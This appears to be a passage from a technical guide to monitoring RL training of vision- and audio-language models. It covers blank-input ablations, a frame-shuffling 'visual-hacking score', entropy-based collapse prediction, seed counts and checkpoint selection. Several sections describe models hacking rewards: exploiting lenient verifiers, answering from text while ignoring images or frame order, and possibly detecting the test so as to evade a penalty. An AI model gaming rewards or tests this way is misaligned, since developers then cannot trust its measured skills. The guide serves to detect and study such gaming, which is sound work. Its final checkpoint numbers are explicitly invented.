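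| Share of the original answer supplied | Accuracy lost without the recording (points) |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 17 |
| One third | 14 |
| One half | 6 |

The text gradually replaces the recording, but not completely, even halfway through. All three losses are significantly different from zero. The questions were chosen because they require the audio, so the loss would probably be smaller on an ordinary set.

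However, removing the recording stops later tokens from attending to it and also makes the model recompute its internal states for the partial answer without the audio. In normal use, the states at "a rooster crows" may hold details that the words leave out, such as how far away the bird sounds, and later tokens can retrieve them without attending to the recording again. The 6-point loss shows that the words alone are insufficient, but not that later tokens need to attend to the recording. Blocking attention to the recording only for later tokens, much as RECAP did with images, would keep the earlier states intact and test whether those tokens still need the recording.

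Replacing the recording with silence tests more directly whether a model's answer depends on the audio. On 200 MMAU questions chosen because the base model fails them without audio, the MAPO model scored 67% with the recording and 17% with silence, while the GRPO model scored 60% and 21%. On 200 randomly chosen MMAU questions, the two models still scored 45.5% and 46.0% with silence.

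## Monitoring a run and judging its result

Testing a model with silence or a blank image needs no extra training, so a developer can repeat the test throughout a run. Repeating it helps because the reward curve alone can't show whether the model is learning the task or exploiting the reward. If the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the policy may be solving 20 more questions in every hundred, or the verifier may be accepting 20 more wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a catalogue of failures from mostly text-only runs on a small budget, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

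### What to measure and how often

| Measurement | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each source of questions | Every step | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts |
| Share of groups with mixed rewards | Every step | Groups mixed by lucky guesses |
| Entropy, KL divergence, answer length | Every step | Shortcuts that leave the text looking normal |
| Largest gap between rollout and training probabilities | Every step | Errors that both programs share |
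| Held-out accuracy, with and without the image | Every 5 steps at first, later every 25 | Skills the questions don't need |
| Accuracy on paired images | Same | Skills outside the paired set |
| Oracle's verdict on sampled answers | Every 25 to 50 steps | The oracle's own mistakes |

The per-step measurements add little computation, since the training program already computes most of them. The other intervals are suggestions based on how fast published failures developed. According to Verma, exploding token ratios in mixture-of-experts models typically develop in under 50 steps, repetitive text in 50 to 150, and drift away from the reference model in 100 to 300. However, the amount of training in a step varies widely. Ma and colleagues made 32 updates from each batch of rollouts, while other teams make one.

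Frequent checks can use a small set of questions. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point drop but not a two-point one. The oracle can also check a small sample if most of it comes from answers whose reward has risen, as with the newly rewarded failure rate.

Answer length is simple to log but easy to misread. In two of the four settings that Ma and colleagues tested, answers became shorter while accuracy improved. They also counted how often answers used 15 words that suggest the model is checking itself, such as "re-check" and "wait". These words became more common in longer answers, but most of the accuracy gain came from answers without them.

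Another useful check is whether the reasoning supports the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions, and had Qwen3-32B judge whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Accuracy rose during training while agreement generally declined. Rewarding agreement restored it. But when the training prompts also included correct and misleading hints, the policy tended to follow the correct hints for an easy reward and did not learn to tell the two apart, so it is safer to measure the agreement rate than to reward it.

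### When a video model stops using the order of events

A shortcut can take hold within a few steps. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a GRPO-style method to answer questions about videos, keeping the vision encoder frozen. The test set had 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events, separate from the training questions. At each saved checkpoint, the model answered every question twice, once with the video and once with its frames in random order. The visual-hacking score is the share of questions that got the same answer both times:

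$$
\text{VHS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{shuffled}}=\hat y_i^{\text{clean}}\big],
$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and the bracketed term counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the question is what a boy does after picking up a ball. Shuffling the frames destroys the evidence for "after", so a model that relies on the order of events should often change its answer. A model that answers from the wording or from one telling frame will not. If the second answer were a random guess, the score would be about 0.2.

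With a reward for correctness and format only, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose sharply until step 24 and levelled off at 0.91. A run with a second random seed rose over the same steps and reached 0.90. Testing only every 50 steps would have missed the transition. Before the rise, the model already gave the same answer to three quarters of the questions, so training strengthened a tendency that was largely present from the start.

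Xu then added a counter-reward of adjustable strength $\lambda$:

$$
r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h.
$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled. These are the results after the scores levelled off, with the last column obtained by subtraction:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct, but changed by shuffling |
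|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 55% | 38% | 17% |

At a strength of 1, the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. The score climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 within a 150-step run. At a strength of 2, the score fell earlier but fluctuated more.

To test timing, Xu resumed training from three checkpoints of the run without a penalty, each time for 50 steps with a penalty strength of 1. The score fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the rise. It ended at roughly 0.74 to 0.78 when the penalty began during the rise, and between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began afterward. From this, Xu infers a critical window in which a modest penalty works best.

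The run with the penalty in place from the first step doesn't fit that account well, because the shortcut formed anyway under a penalty of the same strength. The shortcut also reversed later in that run, so a late penalty might need more than 50 steps to work. Each penalised condition is a single run of one model, so the differences could be due to chance.

The fall in accuracy is a bigger concern. Xu suggests that the penalty removed accuracy inflated by the shortcut and left a core of correct answers based on the video. Between penalty strengths of 0 and 2, the share of answers that stay correct when the frames are shuffled fell by 40 points. Only 13 of those points became correct answers that depend on frame order, and the other 27 became errors. This is unsurprising, because the reward formula means the policy can gain by answering wrongly. At a strength of 1, a correct, well-formatted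 answer that stays correct after shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At a strength of 2, the same correct answer earns −1.

The penalty and the score also use the same shuffling, so the policy was trained on the test used to evaluate it. It could lower the score by detecting shuffled frames and changing its answer, without understanding the order of events any better. A high score shows only that frame order has little effect on the model's answers. The model may still use what the frames show, because shuffling leaves each one intact. Testing it on blank videos would help show whether it ignores the video altogether. Until someone repeats the experiment with a separate test, the score is more useful for monitoring than for training.

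### Predicting a collapse from entropy

Shortcuts can develop while the text looks normal, but many collapses show up in the entropy. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, estimate how much each token's update will change it. If $p$ is the distribution over next tokens, $p_s$ the probability of the sampled token, $A$ its advantage, $\rho$ the ratio of new to old probability and $\eta$ the learning rate, the predicted change is

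$$
\widehat{\Delta H}=\eta\rho A\Big(\sum_j p_j u_j-u_s\Big),\qquad u_j=p_j\big(H(p)+\log p_j\big).
$$

Here $j$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $u_s$ is the value of $u_j$ for the sampled token. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the advantage is +1 and the ratio is 1, rewarding the rare token changes entropy by $+0.36\eta$ and rewarding the common one changes it by $-0.04\eta$. A few rewarded rare tokens can therefore raise entropy more than many rewarded common ones lower it. A negative advantage reverses both signs.

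The program averages the estimate over the tokens in each update and keeps a running total of the averages. YSS and colleagues compared this total with measured entropy in four collapsed runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 updates and stayed down for at least ten. Before the collapse, the rank correlation between the running total and the measured entropy was 0.76 to 0.95.

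The estimate may add little as an alarm beyond a plot of entropy itself, because the two began to rise at about the same time. YSS and colleagues don't report its lead time or false-alarm rate. It is more useful for finding the updates responsible for instability. When they removed updates with a predicted entropy change above 0.1 or 0.2 (calculated without the learning rate), all four runs stayed stable for as long as they were shown. When they also removed updates predicted to lower entropy by more than 0.1, every run collapsed earlier than with no filter. Training on fewer tokens can't be the only reason the first filter helped, since runs with the second filter trained on even fewer. Two more seeds in one of the four settings gave the same pattern.

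**The method has not been tested on multimodal training.** All the tasks used only text, even for Gemma3-4B, which can accept images. The team also chose clipping limits that made the runs prone to collapse, allowing token ratios of up to 10, compared with 1.24 in *Youtu-VL*. It is unknown whether the estimate gives a useful warning in an ordinary vision-language run.

Entropy can also fall too far, which an alarm for rising entropy would miss. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes falling entropy as common in GRPO, and Zhao and colleagues saw the entropy of their vision-language model's answers decline steadily. A long cold start can make this worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared checkpoints after 1 and 5.8 passes over the supervised data. On a measure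 that tracks the worst token, the 1-pass checkpoint had 4.3 times the entropy of the other at step 10 of GRPO and 12.3 times at step 400. The overtrained policy eventually wrote nearly identical rollouts and had almost nothing to learn from. A developer should set upper and lower limits on entropy, based on a healthy run of the same model.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. Zhao and colleagues found that the seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training datasets. Ma and colleagues advise averaging three runs, and several newer projects follow this advice. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B three times with DAPO and three times with a new method. The new method's gains over DAPO were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a mean of 3.15 and a 95% confidence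 interval from 1.64 to 4.65.

A third run makes the confidence interval much narrower. For gains with a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval extends about $9.0s$ either side of the mean with two runs, $2.5s$ with three and $1.2s$ with five. Here $s$ is 0.61, so two runs with the same spread would have given 3.15 ± 5.5, which is compatible with no gain. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, shows a similar pattern over 20 seeds. Its intervals shrank from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five.

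Collecting many answers from a few training runs is not a substitute for doing more runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compared a variant of GRPO with the original on two seeds and found gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points, only the first of them statistically significant. Pooling 21,342 answers made the combined gain highly significant, but pooling mainly reduces uncertainty about the test questions, and there are still only two training runs per method. *DyCo-RL* (2026) provides stronger evidence, with average gains of 1.8 points at 3B and 2.3 at 7B over three seeds. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) also used three seeds and improved on its baseline in 25 of 27 comparisons, with both exceptions coming from the same seed.

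Repeating only the evaluation measures how much scores vary between tests of the same model, not between training runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B three times, with the model always picking the most probable token, and the scores had standard deviations below 0.5 points. The benchmark's developers warn against using that figure to compare models, because the choice of test questions is a larger source of uncertainty. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500.

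Most of these repeats come from the team that proposed the method. Ma and colleagues released their code to make outside replication easier, but in the work described here, the closest thing to an outside replication comes from two teams whose findings agree on blind training with Geometry3K.

### Scores that aren't comparable

The same model can have very different scores on the same test. Ma and colleagues measured 40.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 601 Geometry3K test problems, and gained only 1.4 points on average from training. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, by Ye and colleagues, reports a gain of 24.8 points to 48.3%, which implies a starting score of 23.5%. The training recipes differed, but they can't explain the 17-point gap between the untrained models. Differences in prompts and answer extraction probably explain much of it.

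A model's score can rise just because the grader can extract more of its answers. If a model solves 60% of the problems but the grader can extract only 80% of both its right and wrong answers, it scores 48%. If training raises the extractable share to 99%, the score rises to about 59% with no improvement in problem solving. Reporting the share of extractable answers before and after training would reveal this.

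Some evaluations compare the probabilities of the option letters immediately after the question instead of extracting an answer from the model's output. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures something different from letting the model reason and then reading its answer. A model told to reason first may give most of its probability to a word like "Let", and the probabilities left for A, B, C and D may be poor predictors of its eventual choice.

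Multiple-choice scores also need the correction for guessing. Shuffling the options helps detect a preference for one letter, but doesn't remove lucky guesses. Adding an "I'm not sure" option doesn't remove them either. When Zhao and colleagues added one, five trained models chose it on only 0.6% to 8.1% of ordinary questions on average, and their accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set also inflates the result. Ma and colleagues' trained model averaged 42.0% on Geometry3K across all epochs, but 45.0% across each run's best epoch. Using only the best epochs would raise the apparent gain over the untrained model from 1.4 points to 4.4. A developer should choose the checkpoint on validation questions and use the test set once.

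A weak baseline has the same effect, even if it doesn't collapse like the run behind PAPO's largest reported gain. *DISCOVER* (2026), which selects training questions during a run, reports that neither of the two rival methods it adapted collapsed. But one version of a rival, limited to a tenth of the question pool, left 88.9% of the eligible questions without new feedback after the first scan. *DISCOVER* also tested that rival without the limit, which makes the comparison fairer. Ideally, each method would get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings.

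### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward up, held-out accuracy down | Exploited verifier | Oracle on newly rewarded answers | Repair verifier, return to earlier checkpoint |
| Format perfect, accuracy flat | Layout learned without content, or failed extraction | Read raw answers | Fix extraction, reward format only with correct answers |
| Similar gain in blind training | Learning from text alone | Paired images | Questions that require the image |
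| Benchmark up, paired accuracy down | Lost grounding | Compare with starting model | Earlier checkpoint, constructed questions |
| Few mixed groups | Questions too easy or too hard | Success rate per question | Resample questions |
| Entropy near zero | Repeated reinforcement of common answers | Compare rollouts within groups | Higher upper clipping limit |
| Entropy surge, garbled text | Stray tokens or program mismatch | Score saved answers in both programs | Filter tokens, match numerics |
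| More clipping with an image bonus | Bonus too strong | Run without bonus | Lower weight, entropy penalty |
| Longer answers, flat accuracy | Loss favours long answers | Tokens per correct answer | Average within rollouts, cap length |
| Format errors only at evaluation | Different prompt templates | Compare full prompts | Use one template |

### Choosing between two checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is training a model to read business charts and has saved two checkpoints from one run. The benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each. The paired test has 300 pairs of charts that differ in one value, and the model must answer correctly for both charts to get credit for a pair.

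| Invented result | Starting model | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with images | 54% | 62% | 60% |
| Benchmark without images | 32% | 45% | 30% |
| Drop when images are removed | 22 points | 17 points | 30 points |
| Accuracy on paired images | 55% | 48% | 61% |

Suppose checkpoint A answers 110 benchmark questions correctly that B misses, and B answers 90 that A misses. A leads by 20 questions, but the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{110+90}=14$, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On the paired test, suppose A alone solves 21 pairs and B alone solves 60. B leads by 39 pairs with a standard error of $\sqrt{21+60}=9$, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

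The scores without images support the same conclusion. Corrected for guessing, A keeps $(45-25)/(62-25)=54\%$ of its performance without images and B keeps 14%. A also gained 13 points without images but only 8 with them, so it may have learned mostly to answer from the text. B's larger drop isn't enough reason to prefer it, because a model that refuses to answer when the image is missing would also show a large drop. The developer should check for this by reading some of the answers B gave without images.

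B is the better choice for reading charts. A has become worse than the starting model at noticing a changed value, and its two-point lead on the benchmark doesn't make up for that. A would be worth reconsidering if most of the intended questions could be answered from their text alone and a larger test confirmed its lead. Before releasing B, the developer should test it on new charts, since the scores used to choose a checkpoint slightly overstate its performance.
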